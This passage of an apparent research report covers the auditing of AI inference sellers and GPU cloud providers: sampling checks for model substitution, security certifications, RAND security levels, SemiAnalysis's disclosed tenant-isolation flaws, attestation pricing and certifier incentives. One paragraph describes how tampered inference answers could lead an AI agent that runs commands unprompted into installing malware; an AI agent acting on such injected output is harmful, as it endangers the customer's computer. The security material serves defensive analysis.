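With f = 0.05, d = 0.9 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.955^100, or about 99%. The total number of requests doesn't appear in the formula, so 100 checks are as effective for a seller with ten million requests as for one with ten thousand. At AFTUNE's speeds, 100 checks would take 45 minutes at most.

Rare cheating is harder to find. For a 95% chance of detection, an auditor needs 66 checks if the seller cheats on 5% of requests, 332 if it cheats on 1%, and more than 3,300 if it cheats on 0.1%. More checks also make a false alarm more likely. If each check wrongly fails an honest answer 1% of the time, 100 checks of honest answers have a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Checks on single requests therefore need a false-alarm rate very close to zero, or the auditor has to require several failures before acting.

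More sampling does not help when d is zero, as it nearly was in *API-TAIL* for the older release of the same model at default settings. The auditor would then need a different kind of test.

Audits deter cheating only if the seller's expected loss is at least its gain. If the seller gains G by cheating and has a probability P of being caught, then F, everything it loses when caught, including any refund, must be at least G ÷ P. For example, a seller that handles 100 million requests a month and saves 0.2 cents each time it uses a cheaper model gains $10,000 a month by cheating on 5% of requests. With 100 checks, a penalty of about $10,100 is enough to deter it. With only ten checks, P falls to 37% and the penalty must be at least $27,100. A refund alone never deters cheating, because the seller keeps its gain whenever the audit misses.

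An established company also loses customers when an auditor exposes it, which may cost far more than any contractual penalty. An anonymous reseller doesn't face that risk. Four of the 17 shadow APIs have already closed, and their customers would have had trouble collecting anything. A penalty against such a seller is credible only if a third party already holds the money as a deposit.

The formula also assumes that the seller cannot tell a test from a real request. If the seller recognises a share r of the tests and answers those honestly, the chance of detection becomes 1 − (1 − fd(1 − r))^n. The table uses the same example with 100 checks.

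| Share of tests the seller recognises | Chance of detection | Penalty needed to offset a $10,000 gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | $10,100 |
| 50% | 90% | $11,100 |
| 90% | 36% | $27,500 |
| 100% | 0% | No penalty is enough |

At 90%, the auditor would need more than 1,000 checks to get back to 99%. Sellers can recognise tests by looking for questions from well-known benchmarks, the same question repeated many times, or anything in a published test set, such as the half that Moonshot has released.

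AFTUNE and Tokenprov avoid this problem because the auditor chooses what to check after the seller has answered and committed to its records. An auditor can get some of the same benefit without the seller's cooperation by applying an output test to a customer's past requests. The seller could not have recognised these as tests because they were ordinary requests when it answered them. But the auditor would have to read them, so a hospital, for example, would need to run the test itself or trust the auditor with patient records.

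## Security standards, audits and certificates for AI data centres

An inference seller can run the right model, count its tokens correctly and still leave customers' requests where another tenant can read them. Buyers who worry about this usually ask the provider for a document, most often a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. US government agencies look for an authorisation from FedRAMP, a programme that lets them share security reviews of cloud services. All three schemes are older than the neocloud business.

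### How the three procedures work

| | SOC 2 examination | ISO/IEC 27001 certification | FedRAMP authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria | AICPA, the American accountants' institute | The international standards bodies ISO and IEC | The US government, using a catalogue of controls called NIST SP 800-53 |
| Who chooses the scope | The provider's management | The provider, subject to the certifier's review | The provider proposes a boundary and an agency accepts it |
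| What the assessor looks at | Samples of records | Documents, interviews, and samples of records and sites | Every required control at first, plus scans and a trial attack |
| What results | A report with the auditor's opinion | A certificate | A federal official's permission to use the service |
| How long it stands | No expiry date, but customers usually want a new report each year | Three years, with a check at least once a year | As long as the provider keeps up its reporting and reassessments |

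In a SOC 2 examination, the provider's management decides which services and sites to include, and which of five subjects to cover (only security is compulsory). Management also describes the system, lists its controls and asserts that they meet the criteria. An accounting firm then tests the controls. If the provider says it closes the accounts of departing staff within a day, the auditor might pick 25 people who left that year and look up when each account closed. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges only the design of the controls on one date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also judges whether they worked over a period, usually three to 12 months, and lists the tests and any exceptions found. Readers of either report rely on the auditor having really done the tests, which is at issue in the allegations against the compliance company Delve, discussed later.

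A neocloud that leases its building can leave the landlord's controls out of its SOC 2 examination, as long as the report discloses the omission. The customer then needs the landlord's own report to learn who can enter the server room. A SOC 2 report's coverage also ends on a fixed date. The neocloud's management may issue a "bridge letter" for the months since then, but the auditor does not check it.

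ISO/IEC 27001 covers how a company manages risk. The provider lists its risks, decides what to do about each one, and compares its chosen controls with the 93 in an annex to the standard. It has to justify any it leaves out. The certifier first reviews the documents, then visits to check whether staff follow them. The provider may accept a risk if it follows its own procedure for doing so. The certificate therefore shows that the provider has a working method for handling risks within the stated scope, but gives little information about any particular server.

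FedRAMP gives the provider less choice, because the government sorts services into low, moderate and high impact according to the harm a breach would do, and sets a fixed list of controls for each category. An independent assessor tests the controls, and an agency official reads the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. After that, the provider has traditionally had to send vulnerability scans every month and have an assessor retest some of the controls every year. FedRAMP has been changing these rules since 2025, when it began piloting 20x, a route that relies more on automated evidence. Some providers get authorisation only for a separate government version of their service, so a commercial tenant should also check that the authorisation boundary covers the version it uses.

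### What these schemes miss in an AI data center

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) compares SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and several NIST standards with the needs of a data center that trains advanced models. It finds many of the controls still useful, but concludes that the standards were written for a different kind of facility.

Companies have traditionally guarded the edge of a network and inspected the traffic that crosses it. In a training cluster, most of the traffic runs between GPUs, often too fast to inspect, and the network between them has no natural place for security controls. Security standards also do not name model weights or checkpoints as things to protect, although anyone who steals a checkpoint has a complete copy of the model. They also do not adequately cover the small management computers on each server, which let staff restart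 and reconfigure machines remotely. An attacker who controls the network connecting these computers may be able to move through the whole cluster.

The three schemes handle these gaps differently. A careful provider could put weight theft on its ISO risk list, and a SOC 2 auditor could test controls on checkpoints if management had listed any. FedRAMP's fixed list is harder to shorten, but it covers only threats foreseen when it was written. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends keeping NIST SP 800-53 as a base and adding an overlay, which is a set of extra instructions that adapt general controls to a particular setting.

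Its analysis covers only data centers with one owner and one tenant. Operators of rented clusters must also keep tenants apart. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a GPU whose memory was not properly cleared, which lets the next tenant read the previous tenant's data.

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on interviews and input from 21 security experts, also found that no standard existed specifically for AI data centers. It argues that one would let companies show investors, insurers and customers how secure they are, much as a credible certificate helps the better sellers in Akerlof's market. However, it points out that some of the harm from a breach falls on national security and on competitors rather than on the company itself. Customers would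 probably not pay for protection against that harm even if they could see exactly what they were buying, so a certificate alone won't produce enough security.

### RAND's five levels

Most of the new work starts from RAND's five security levels. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines each level by the kind of attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
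|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

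According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company, the researchers identified 38 attack methods and estimated how feasible each would be for each class of attacker.

These levels are easy to adopt as goals but hard to audit, because an inspector can check whether a door has two locks but not whether a building would withstand an attack by 1,000 people with a billion dollars. RAND published sets of measures that should roughly achieve each level, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its warning that these are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". The same evaluation describes an AI developer whose safety framework promises security "generally aligned with" a RAND level but adds that this refers to RAND's goals rather than its lists of measures, so an outside auditor would have little to check.

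### The SL5 draft and who would certify it

The SL5 Task Force is trying to turn the top security level, SL5, into requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes it as a project to give US AI labs the option of reaching SL5 within months of choosing to. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. Its 43 controls, grouped in ten families, are written as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53 and concentrate on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

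The draft requires the network that handles protected models to be entirely separate from the internet. The weights stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only tested and signed code can run. A physical limit on the outgoing connection slows any theft that gets past the other defences. The draft has not set the limit, but at one megabit per second, copying a one-terabyte model would take about three months. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is in the secure area, and anyone without the highest level of vetting needs an escort. These rules would cover much of what is needed for the certificate of custody that hardware attestation requires.

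Other parts depend on products that don't exist yet. The draft calls for AI chips that resist physical tampering and isolate their own memory, whereas NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the processor for that isolation. By contrast, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that an SL5 site could be built now with proven technology. But RAND's design is only for running finished models, with fixed software, few connections and little physical access. The report recommends such sites mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

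The SL5 draft's rules for the building come from the US intelligence agencies' standard for rooms that hold secret material. The government accredits those rooms, but under the draft the company's chief security officer or site security manager accredits the building. Thiergart and colleagues' open questions include whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation, and what that would imply for a site's actual security.

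Self-certification probably gives a tenant or lender little assurance. The certifying officer works for a company that has already paid for the building and wants to open it, and nobody outside the company has to agree with the verdict. Self-certification could still be a useful internal checklist for a company that sincerely wants to be secure. The draft's contributors include senior security staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and the neocloud Fluidstack. They know the practical problems well, but their employers are among the companies that would be assessed against the standard.

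### NIST's draft and two standards in preparation

NIST released Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, on July 27, 2026, and took comments until September 25. The draft divides a data center into four zones (computing, storage, access and management) and describes 14 groups of threats and challenges. Its advice includes checking every user and device continuously, using confidential computing, and requiring a person to approve critical actions such as deploying a new model.

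The draft's advice is sensible but too general to audit against. It describes itself as groundwork for later guidelines and says that established standards for AI data center security are lacking. It leaves out the building, its power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff. NIST plans to cover these separately, so tenants worried about a technician with an interposer will have to wait for that work.

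NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, but it may not remain so in practice. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that earlier NIST publications, including SP 800-53, ended up in government contracts, and says the final version of this guidance could too.

NIST held a workshop in July as part of its own effort to develop standards, which its *Securing AI Data Center* (2026) describes. The agenda (NIST, 2026) lists talks on two more standards, a "RAND SL3 Standard" by Jair Aguirre of RAND and a security standard framework from CAISI, the US government's center for AI standards, by Bennett Tomlinson. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives CAISI's new name. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that a September order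 told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence".

Neither text appears to be public yet. The SL3 standard may turn out to be the most useful of the new documents for ordinary tenants, because these tenants face criminals and dishonest insiders more often than billion-dollar spying operations, and a neocloud could plausibly afford the defences.

None of these new standards appears to have an approved assessor or a certificate yet. A provider that advertises "SL3 security" today is relying on its own assessment. By contrast, the US defense department already has an assessment scheme for its contractors, called CMMC. According to MITRE's *Compliance Control Mapping Methodology* (2026), an annex to the draft framework described earlier, CMMC Level 2 has 110 controls, and third-party assessments became a requirement in November 2026.

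### What SemiAnalysis found when it tested the locks

Certificates describe a provider's controls, but a customer can also try some of the doors. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, report security tests that SemiAnalysis ran between April and July 2026 while preparing ClusterMAX 3.0. The researchers tested 32 clusters at 25 providers in depth. They looked for outdated software and bad settings, using only weaknesses that were already public, some of them for more than three years. They found several ways in which providers had failed to keep tenants apart:

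- One provider ran different customers' work on the same servers under one shared control system, against the advice of the company that makes the software. The programs on the cluster were at least two years out of date. The researchers showed that one tenant could run commands inside another's environment, using a second account that they controlled themselves.
- Another provider's monitoring dashboard showed each customer only its own data, but the access key behind it could read every customer's logs and performance figures.
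- On one cluster's internal network, the researchers could see 532 machine names and endpoints, including those of other customers. On a second they could see 80 machines, although their own four servers could not reach each other.
- At several providers, they broke out of a container and gained full control of the virtual machine around it. They did not try to break out of the virtual machine, which was the next barrier.
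- On at least one server, a tenant could reach the small computer inside the network card that is supposed to enforce the separation between tenants. Changes made there can survive when the provider wipes the server for its next customer.

The affected customers included banks, telecoms companies, universities, research institutions, AI labs and the national intelligence agency of one of the world's ten largest economies. The researchers list mostly operating information from the shared dashboard, such as project names, GPU usage and the number of requests a model had received. Exposing this information is less serious than losing files or weights, though an intelligence agency would presumably still want to keep it private.

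The shared control system put more at risk because one tenant was a prominent inference seller. Other tenants could have read its customers' requests, and an attacker could have changed the answers. This is especially dangerous for customers who let an AI agent run commands without asking, because a false answer could lead the agent to install malware on the customer's computer. The seller's customers had no contract with the neocloud and may not have known it was involved.

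### How SemiAnalysis handled disclosure

SemiAnalysis told every provider what it had found, explained how to fix it and gave them 90 days before publication. All met that deadline. SemiAnalysis either checked each fix itself or received written confirmation. One provider fixed a serious vulnerability within a week, while the one with the shared control system needed several months and repeated reminders.

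When a provider was slow, silent or hostile, SemiAnalysis also warned the provider's current and prospective customers and its investors. An auditor normally cannot do this, because the provider is its client and its findings are confidential. After SemiAnalysis mentioned the 532 visible endpoints in an April report, the affected provider's marketing team asked it twice to remove or reword the sentence. SemiAnalysis kept the finding and corrected the month of the test.

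Outsiders have few other ways to get paid for reporting such problems. Together AI is the only neocloud the researchers know of that pays people who find flaws in its systems. The others offer at most a contact address.

### What the sample cannot show

According to the article's title, most neoclouds are bad at security, but Nanos and colleagues do not establish how common each failure is. SemiAnalysis tracks more than 300 providers but tested only the 25 that gave it a cluster, and those with the worst security may have had good reason not to take part. The tests could also overstate the problem. One provider said that it had left out a security setting in the rush to hand over the machines, and that the cluster had not yet finished its production checks, so paying customers may have had a safer one.

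The results also don't show whether certificates help. The article does not name the providers with the most serious failures, so readers can't check whether they held a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate at the time, or whether either covered the faulty cluster. A fair test would compare the failure rates of certified and uncertified providers. SemiAnalysis could probably do this, since it knows who the providers are and already reviews their security documents for its ratings.

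### A yearly document and weekly patches

Several of the failures involved software that the provider should have updated long before. In 2025, NVIDIA fixed the flaw that allowed the container break-outs. SemiAnalysis updates its list of minimum safe versions daily, but only a handful of the neoclouds it tested tracked security bulletins automatically. Most of the others patched on a fixed cycle of a month or longer.

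With monthly patching, a flaw that becomes public on a random day stays open for about 15 days on average, compared with three and a half days with weekly patching. Guo and Tomlinson report that the time between a flaw's publication and its first known use in an attack has fallen sharply since 2018. FedRAMP's traditional rules gave providers 30 days to fix a high-risk flaw, which looks slow given that trend.

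An annual SOC 2 audit may not reveal that a provider patches too slowly, because the auditor mostly tests whether the provider kept to its own controls. A provider that promises monthly patches and delivers them can get a clean result, while one that promises weekly patches and misses two weeks may get an exception. The auditor is also supposed to judge whether the promised schedule is adequate, but SOC 2 sets no fixed patching deadline to compare it with.

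An audit can also miss problems because it checks only a sample of servers. Suppose 5% of a provider's servers lack an important update and the auditor checks 25 at random. The chance of finding nothing wrong is 0.95^25, or about 28%. If only 1% lack the update, the chance is about 78%. An attacker can scan all the servers and needs to find only one without the update.

Results can vary even within a single provider. In SemiAnalysis's tests, one Azure environment passed two software checks, but another was running an NVIDIA driver below the minimum version. A tenant could not tell from a company-wide certificate which of the two it was getting.

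The time providers take to fix old flaws seems to be a more immediate reason for faster patching than a flood of new ones. Nanos and colleagues expected AI tools to have caused such a flood, but found no clear increase in new flaws in most of the essential software they use. They did find a surge in NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software, which they thought more likely to reflect its growing use and faster changes.

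### Turning hardware attestation into audit evidence

MITRE proposes to partly fill the gap between audits by linking its framework for continuous hardware attestation to the controls that auditors already use. An annex matches each kind of evidence to specific controls in SOC 2, NIST SP 800-53, the defense department's scheme, and the US rules for health records and payment cards.

A control might require the provider to enforce secure settings. If a machine passes the relevant checks, including one for the minimum version of its protected environment, the framework's appraiser signs a short statement that names the control, the machine, the evidence and the time. MITRE recommends that the statement remain valid only until the machine's next report, normally a minute later. If the machine fails a check, the statement expires at once. An auditor could then review a year's record for every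 protected machine instead of a sample of 25.

This would be an improvement for patching, provided somebody keeps the list of minimum versions up to date. If the list were out of date, a machine running an equally old version would pass every check, all year. The auditor would therefore have to examine how the provider maintains the list.

The mapping covers only a small part of an audit. MITRE says the evidence is relevant to about 21 of the 110 controls in the defense scheme, or 19%, although its table lists only 13. The mapping excludes staff background checks, plans for handling incidents, physical access and anything that requires human judgement. MITRE says the signed statements do not replace formal audits.

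Some of the annex's claims for SOC 2 look too generous. It marks all eight criteria it lists as fully covered, including one on logical and physical access, even though it elsewhere excludes physical security. Another criterion is whether the provider grants and removes access correctly. The framework can withdraw a machine's keys when the machine fails a check, but this does not show that the provider closed a former employee's account. MITRE presents the mapping as a starting point for public review and warns that auditors may read the controls differently.

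Continuous evidence would also have missed much of what SemiAnalysis found. The framework measures what runs inside a machine's protected environment, and the dashboard's access key, the settings of the shared network and the computer in the network card are outside it. Confidential computing might have kept an intruder from reading the tenants' memory in some of these cases, but the signed statements would probably still have shown a pass. Someone has to log in as a tenant and see what else is visible to find such faults, and repeat the test whenever the provider changes the cluster.

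## What verification firms sell and who pays them

Retesting a cluster after every change takes skilled people. The tenant could pay them, as could the provider, a lender, or a chip maker that wants to sell more chips.

| Product | Who pays | How the seller makes money |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation verdicts | Often nobody directly | Chip sales, or paid support |
| Confidential computing | The tenant or end customer | A higher price per GPU-hour, or a price per token |
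| Audits and certificates | The provider | A fee for each examination or certification |
| Ratings | Investors and companies that buy research | Subscriptions, data and consulting |
| Marketplace checks | The tenant and the owner of the chips | A commission on each rental |
| Due diligence and monitoring | Lenders and investors | Fees for a project or a continuing service |

Providers buy audits largely because customers ask for them. Verda's *Full-stack AI*, for example, lists a SOC 2 report and four ISO certificates on the same page as its GPU prices. A marketplace pays for checks out of its commission. It has reasons to be both strict and lenient, since it loses customers if machines turn out to be fake but earns nothing on machines it rejects.

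### How Intel's verifier became free

Intel at first tried to charge for verification. CRN's *Intel Launches Service To Verify Proper Handling Of Sensitive Data* (2023) describes Intel Trust Authority as a commercial service, part of the then chief executive's push to earn more from software. Intel at one time offered a 30-day free trial. In June 2025, it made the service free for customers who use TEEs at Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud or IBM Cloud, according to Intel's *What's new*.

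Intel now charges only for support. Intel's *Create an account* (2026) describes a free plan with email support during California business hours and two paid plans with telephone support, one of them around the clock. It lists no prices for the paid plans, so customers have to ask. Intel says the free service should speed up the adoption of confidential computing, which runs on processors that Intel sells.

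Other firms charge for something close to the attestation verdict. Automata sells a service that keeps attestation reference data up to date, with free, developer and enterprise plans. According to its *DCAP Dashboard* documentation, free and developer customers get a standard update schedule, while enterprise customers can set their own security thresholds. Anyone can check a signature, so enterprise customers are paying for control over the policy.

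Some software firms sell verification as part of a larger product. *Vast Data launches confidential computing service for sensitive workloads* (Gillin, 2026) describes a confidential mode for Vast Data's AI software. Customers buy a place to run private models, with verification by either the open-source program Trustee or the security company Fortanix.

### What confidential computing costs

The surcharge for confidential computing ranges from no visible charge to about 10%. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists a surcharge of 98 cents an hour for each H100, plus small charges for processors and memory. For a machine with one H100, 26 virtual processors and 234 gigabytes of memory, the surcharge totals about $1.10 an hour, on top of a base price of at least $11 an hour.

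Microsoft appears to charge no premium for confidential computing on its H100 machines. CloudPrice's *Standard NCC40ads H100 v5* lists the confidential version at $6.98 an hour in one eastern US region, and Holori's *Azure standard nc40adsh100 v5 Price* listed the ordinary version at the same price in a neighbouring region in July 2026. CloudPrice and Holori are independent price trackers, and Holori's page names the wrong GPU, so a tenant should confirm the prices with Microsoft.

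At the neocloud Verda, the premium for confidential computing is small compared with ordinary price changes. In August 2026, Verda's *On-demand NVIDIA® GPU instances* listed the RTX PRO 6000, a smaller NVIDIA chip, at $1.89 an hour and its confidential version at $1.93, 2% more. By November 24, *Confidential compute for sensitive AI workloads* listed the confidential version at $2.78. It also listed a confidential B200 at $9.32, less than Verda's price of $9.51 for an ordinary B200 nine days earlier.

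The slowdown from running inside a TEE can cost the tenant more than the surcharge. Phala, which sells computing inside TEEs, puts the overhead at 5% to 15% in *Private Inference*. If a job takes 10% longer on a machine that costs 2% more, the tenant pays about 12% more for the same work.

Customers also have reason to check what they are paying for. Verda tells customers that someone who probes the memory bus would recover only encrypted data, but its service relies on AMD's SEV-SNP, which the TEE.fail attack defeated by probing that bus.

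End customers can buy protected inference by the token. Phala's *Usage pricing for private AI compute* lists GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, at 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens. Phala also rents GPUs with TEE protection from $4.40 an hour.

### Why signed reports are cheap and site visits are not

A computer can check a signed report in milliseconds, and additional checks need no additional human work. If several firms offer the same check, competition should push its price towards the very low cost of running it. A chip maker can offer the check for free because it earns its money elsewhere. Inspectors, by contrast, have to travel to every building and can inspect only one at a time.

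Suppose a neocloud rents out a cluster of 1,024 GPUs in 128 servers at $3.00 per GPU-hour. An automated verifier checks every server once a minute, the default interval in MITRE's draft framework. These checks produce about 67 million reports a year, each costing 0.002 cents to process. An engineer spends a tenth of the year updating the policy and investigating failures.

The alternative is an on-site audit four times a year. Two inspectors spend five days on each visit, including travel and writing up, and open 25 servers, each of which is out of use for four hours. Between visits, a half-time custodian employed by the auditor keeps track of who opens which server. All the costs in the table are invented.

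| Yearly cost | Automated checks | On-site audits |
|---|---|---|
| Processing reports, or visiting the site | $1,350 | $84,000 |
| Rent lost while servers are open | None | $9,600 |
| Engineer or custodian | $25,000 | $60,000 |
| Insurance against the verifier's own mistakes | None | $30,000 |
| Total | $26,350 | $183,600 |
| Cost per GPU-hour | 0.3 cents | 2 cents |
| Extra cost of a second, identical cluster | $1,350 | $183,600 |

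The last row accounts for most of the difference in price. An engineer can apply the same policy to a second cluster, but a second building needs its own visits and custodian. A large firm can therefore undercut a small one in automated verification, but has much less of an advantage in inspection.

On-site audits would still cost less than 1% of this cluster's rent, so a large provider could afford them. A provider with only 64 GPUs would have most of the same costs, which would come to about 32 cents per GPU-hour, or more than a tenth of the rent. Small neoclouds in leased space, where physical security is likely to be weakest, would find the audits hardest to afford. The audits would also miss many servers, since inspectors who opened 25 at random on each visit would have only a 58% chance of opening any particular server during the year.

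The automated service is cheap partly because it carries no liability. If its operator promised to pay $10 million for each wrong verdict and expected to pay once in 200 years, the promise would cost an average of $50,000 a year, nearly twice the cost of everything else the service does.

A person also has to work out what a valid signature covers. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public audit of sellers of attested inference, grades them in stages. It put Redpill's route through the provider Chutes at the lowest stage because the evidence did not include NVIDIA's verdict on the GPU or a hash of the software configuration. The seller Tinfoil reached Stage 1 after the auditor checked that no setting under the operator's control could affect how a customer's prompts were handled. A customer who checked only that the signatures were valid would have missed this difference.

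### How much a monopoly certifier reveals

A certifier also has to decide how much of what it learns to publish. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that, in a class of markets, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum standard. It can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, set out a general model that includes Lizzeri's as a special case. The result depends on several assumptions:

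- Each seller knows the quality of its goods and cannot change it, while buyers do not know it.
- The certifier learns the true quality at no cost. It announces its fee and its disclosure rule in advance and keeps to them.
- Every seller pays the same fee.
- Buyers understand the rule and pay what they expect the goods to be worth. They assume that goods without a certificate are the worst available.

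In Lizzeri's version, each good is worth a fixed amount more to the buyer than to the seller. Many later papers use a simpler version in which every seller has the same cost.

Suppose the value of a GPU-hour to tenants is spread evenly between $1 and $3, and each hour costs $1 to supply. A monopoly certifier gives every seller the same certificate. Tenants pay the average value, $2, for a certified hour and only $1 for an uncertified one. Every seller is therefore willing to pay $1 per hour for the certificate, even though tenants can't use it to tell which hours are better.

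If the certifier published each seller's exact quality and still charged $1, only sellers whose hours were worth at least $2 would buy certification. The certifier would earn an average of 50 cents per hour instead of $1, and no other flat fee would raise that average. The minimum standard matters when some hours are worth less to tenants than the $1 they cost to supply. The certifier would refuse to certify those hours, because including them would lower the price of a certified hour and so the fee it could charge.

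This result depends on the flat fee. If the certifier could charge more for better certificates, it could publish the exact quality of a $2.50 hour and charge that seller $1.50. It would still earn $1 on average, and tenants would be fully informed. Pollrich and Strausz prove that the certifier's maximum profit is the same whether fees are flat or vary with the certificate, so requiring flat fees can leave buyers less informed. Regulators proposed such rules after the 2007–09 financial crisis because fees that rise with the grade tempt rating agencies to inflate grades. The model leaves out that temptation, a large part of the case against letting the audited company pay.

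Lizzeri also showed that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. In the example, a rival could offer an exact report for 10 cents. A seller whose hours are worth $3 would keep $2.90 by switching, instead of the $1 it keeps under the monopoly. Once the best sellers had left, the original certificate would be worth less, and the next-best sellers would have a reason to leave too.

Competition among certifiers may not reveal a seller's exact quality. *Competition in Certification Markets* (Fazeli, 2019) models competing credit raters and finds that the leader sets a high standard while the follower sets the minimum. Buyers would then learn only which of two broad groups a seller belongs to.

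Unlike Lizzeri's sellers, real compute providers also choose their quality, for example by deciding how many spare servers to keep or how quickly to install security updates. In Albano and Lizzeri's *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries*, where quality is costly to produce, a monopoly certifier gives noisy signals of quality. Pollrich and Wagner explain in *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) that a certifier in such a market has to reveal some information, or producers have no incentive to invest. Providers may not know their own quality either. SemiAnalysis told some neoclouds about security flaws, which they then rushed to fix, so its tests produced information that neither providers nor buyers had before.

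The prediction of coarse certificates fits some of this market. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is pass or fail, and so is NVIDIA's Exemplar Cloud status. *Coarse Grades* gives the older example of Underwriters Laboratory, which issues pass/fail labels. It notes that such certifiers typically keep the exact test results confidential. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) also predicts that pass/fail tests will dominate when sellers choose what information to provide. In that paper's model, a monopoly certifier sets a higher standard but tests fewer sellers.

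A Type 2 SOC 2 report is an exception, because it lists the auditor's tests and any failures even though the provider pays. The accountants' institute sets the format, so an individual firm cannot replace the report with a pass mark. ClusterMAX is also more detailed than a pass mark. Its publisher sells research to investors and other readers, who have little use for a rating that does not distinguish between providers.

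### What buyers may do with a rating or a verdict

SemiAnalysis publishes its ClusterMAX ratings for free but restricts their use in finance. Its *Legal Notice* requires prior written consent from anyone who uses ClusterMAX to create, structure, issue or value a financial product. The examples include derivatives, investment funds and indices. A bank that wanted to price GPU-backed notes by the provider's tier would therefore need consent. Ordinary loans are not among the examples, but the list is open-ended, so a careful lender would probably ask too. It is less clear whether SemiAnalysis could enforce the notice against a lender that had never agreed to it.

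The restriction protects products that SemiAnalysis sells to the same people. SemiAnalysis offers consulting and technical due diligence to "the people deploying capital", and refers them to its sales staff for details. It also publishes rental price indexes for three NVIDIA chips, which its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes. Most of the underlying data is available only to paying customers. A public table covers nine kinds of chip but gives prices for only the H100.

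A lender should not treat a high tier as a credit rating. SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Policies* rule out ratings on any securities, and a provider that runs an excellent cluster may still be unable to repay the money it borrowed to do so.

Providers advertise their ratings freely. CoreWeave's *Building for What's Next* promotes the company's Platinum rating and quotes the report on CoreWeave's premium prices. Together AI has a page announcing a Gold rating, although version 2.0 did not include the company in its Gold tier. Readers therefore need to know which version an advertised rating comes from.

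Free verification comes with tighter limits. Under Intel's service agreement (2025), customers need Intel's consent to offer Trust Authority's functions to third parties or to publish comparisons of its performance. They also may not upload content in support of military, law enforcement or national security objectives. A start-up would therefore need Intel's consent to build a paid assurance service on Trust Authority's results, and an independent verifier would have to compete with a free service.

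Intel provides its attestation service "as is" and generally caps its total liability at $25,000. The agreement also excludes lost profits and lost data, with a few exceptions. A company that released its model weights because of a wrong attestation result might therefore recover nothing from Intel, even if the model had cost millions of dollars to train. To cover that loss, the company would need separate insurance or a verifier that charged enough to accept the risk.

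### Which services have paying customers

Audits and certification are an established business, and many compute providers already hold a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate. Customers can now also buy research and due diligence on GPU clouds, which the free ratings advertise. Intel's verifier has users, but there is little public evidence of how many pay for support.

Google, Microsoft and Verda all sell confidential GPUs, but their price lists do not show how many customers buy them. The figures for attested inference suggest a small market. Phala reports that it handled 648,000 tokens on November 11, 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to different model providers. At $15 per million tokens, the highest price on Phala's list, those tokens would have brought in less than $10.

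Phala also says that OpenRouter's service for large companies has sent it more than 18 billion tokens over an unstated period, and that another partner, OODA AI, handles 12 million a day. At the same top price, OODA AI's traffic would bring in at most $180 a day. Phala has real customers, but the revenue from these two partners would not pay for many auditors.

Several of the more ambitious services are still proposals. MITRE's framework for continuous hardware attestation is a draft, AFTUNE and Tokenprov are research designs, and nobody appears to certify data centers to SL5 yet. Proof of Cloud is operating, but only on a small scale.

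Continuous custody of the servers would fill the largest gap in hardware attestation, and at around 2 cents per GPU-hour it would be affordable for a large cluster. The first buyer would probably be an AI developer that rents tens of thousands of GPUs, because it has model weights worth protecting and enough bargaining power to write inspections into the contract. A customer renting eight GPUs has to accept whatever the provider offers.

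## How payment by the audited company distorts audits, and which remedies work

A provider usually offers a report or certificate from a firm that it chose and paid. This arrangement is called issuer-pays, a term from the credit rating business, where the company that issues a bond pays for its rating. Tenants, lenders and insurers want the auditor to find the provider's faults, but the provider decides which firm to hire and pay the next year.

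### Why a strict auditor loses clients

Suppose an audit firm earns $10,000 a year in profit from a neocloud and expects to keep it as a client for five more years. The firm then discovers that the neocloud has not been closing former staff's accounts. If the firm reports this and the neocloud switches auditors, the firm loses $50,000, whereas leaving it out of the report costs nothing unless somebody finds out. If the chance of exposure is 2%, reporting the problem is more profitable only if exposure would cost the firm more than $2.5 million, which may be more than a small firm is worth.

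A provider can get a lenient audit without offering a bribe, by asking several audit firms how they would test its controls and hiring the least demanding one. This gives firms a reason to become known for leniency, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) point out in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

An auditor known for careless work should eventually lose business, but only if customers read the reports, and many ask only whether a report exists. SOC 2 reports also go to a restricted group of readers, so outsiders can't easily compare an auditor's reports on different clients.

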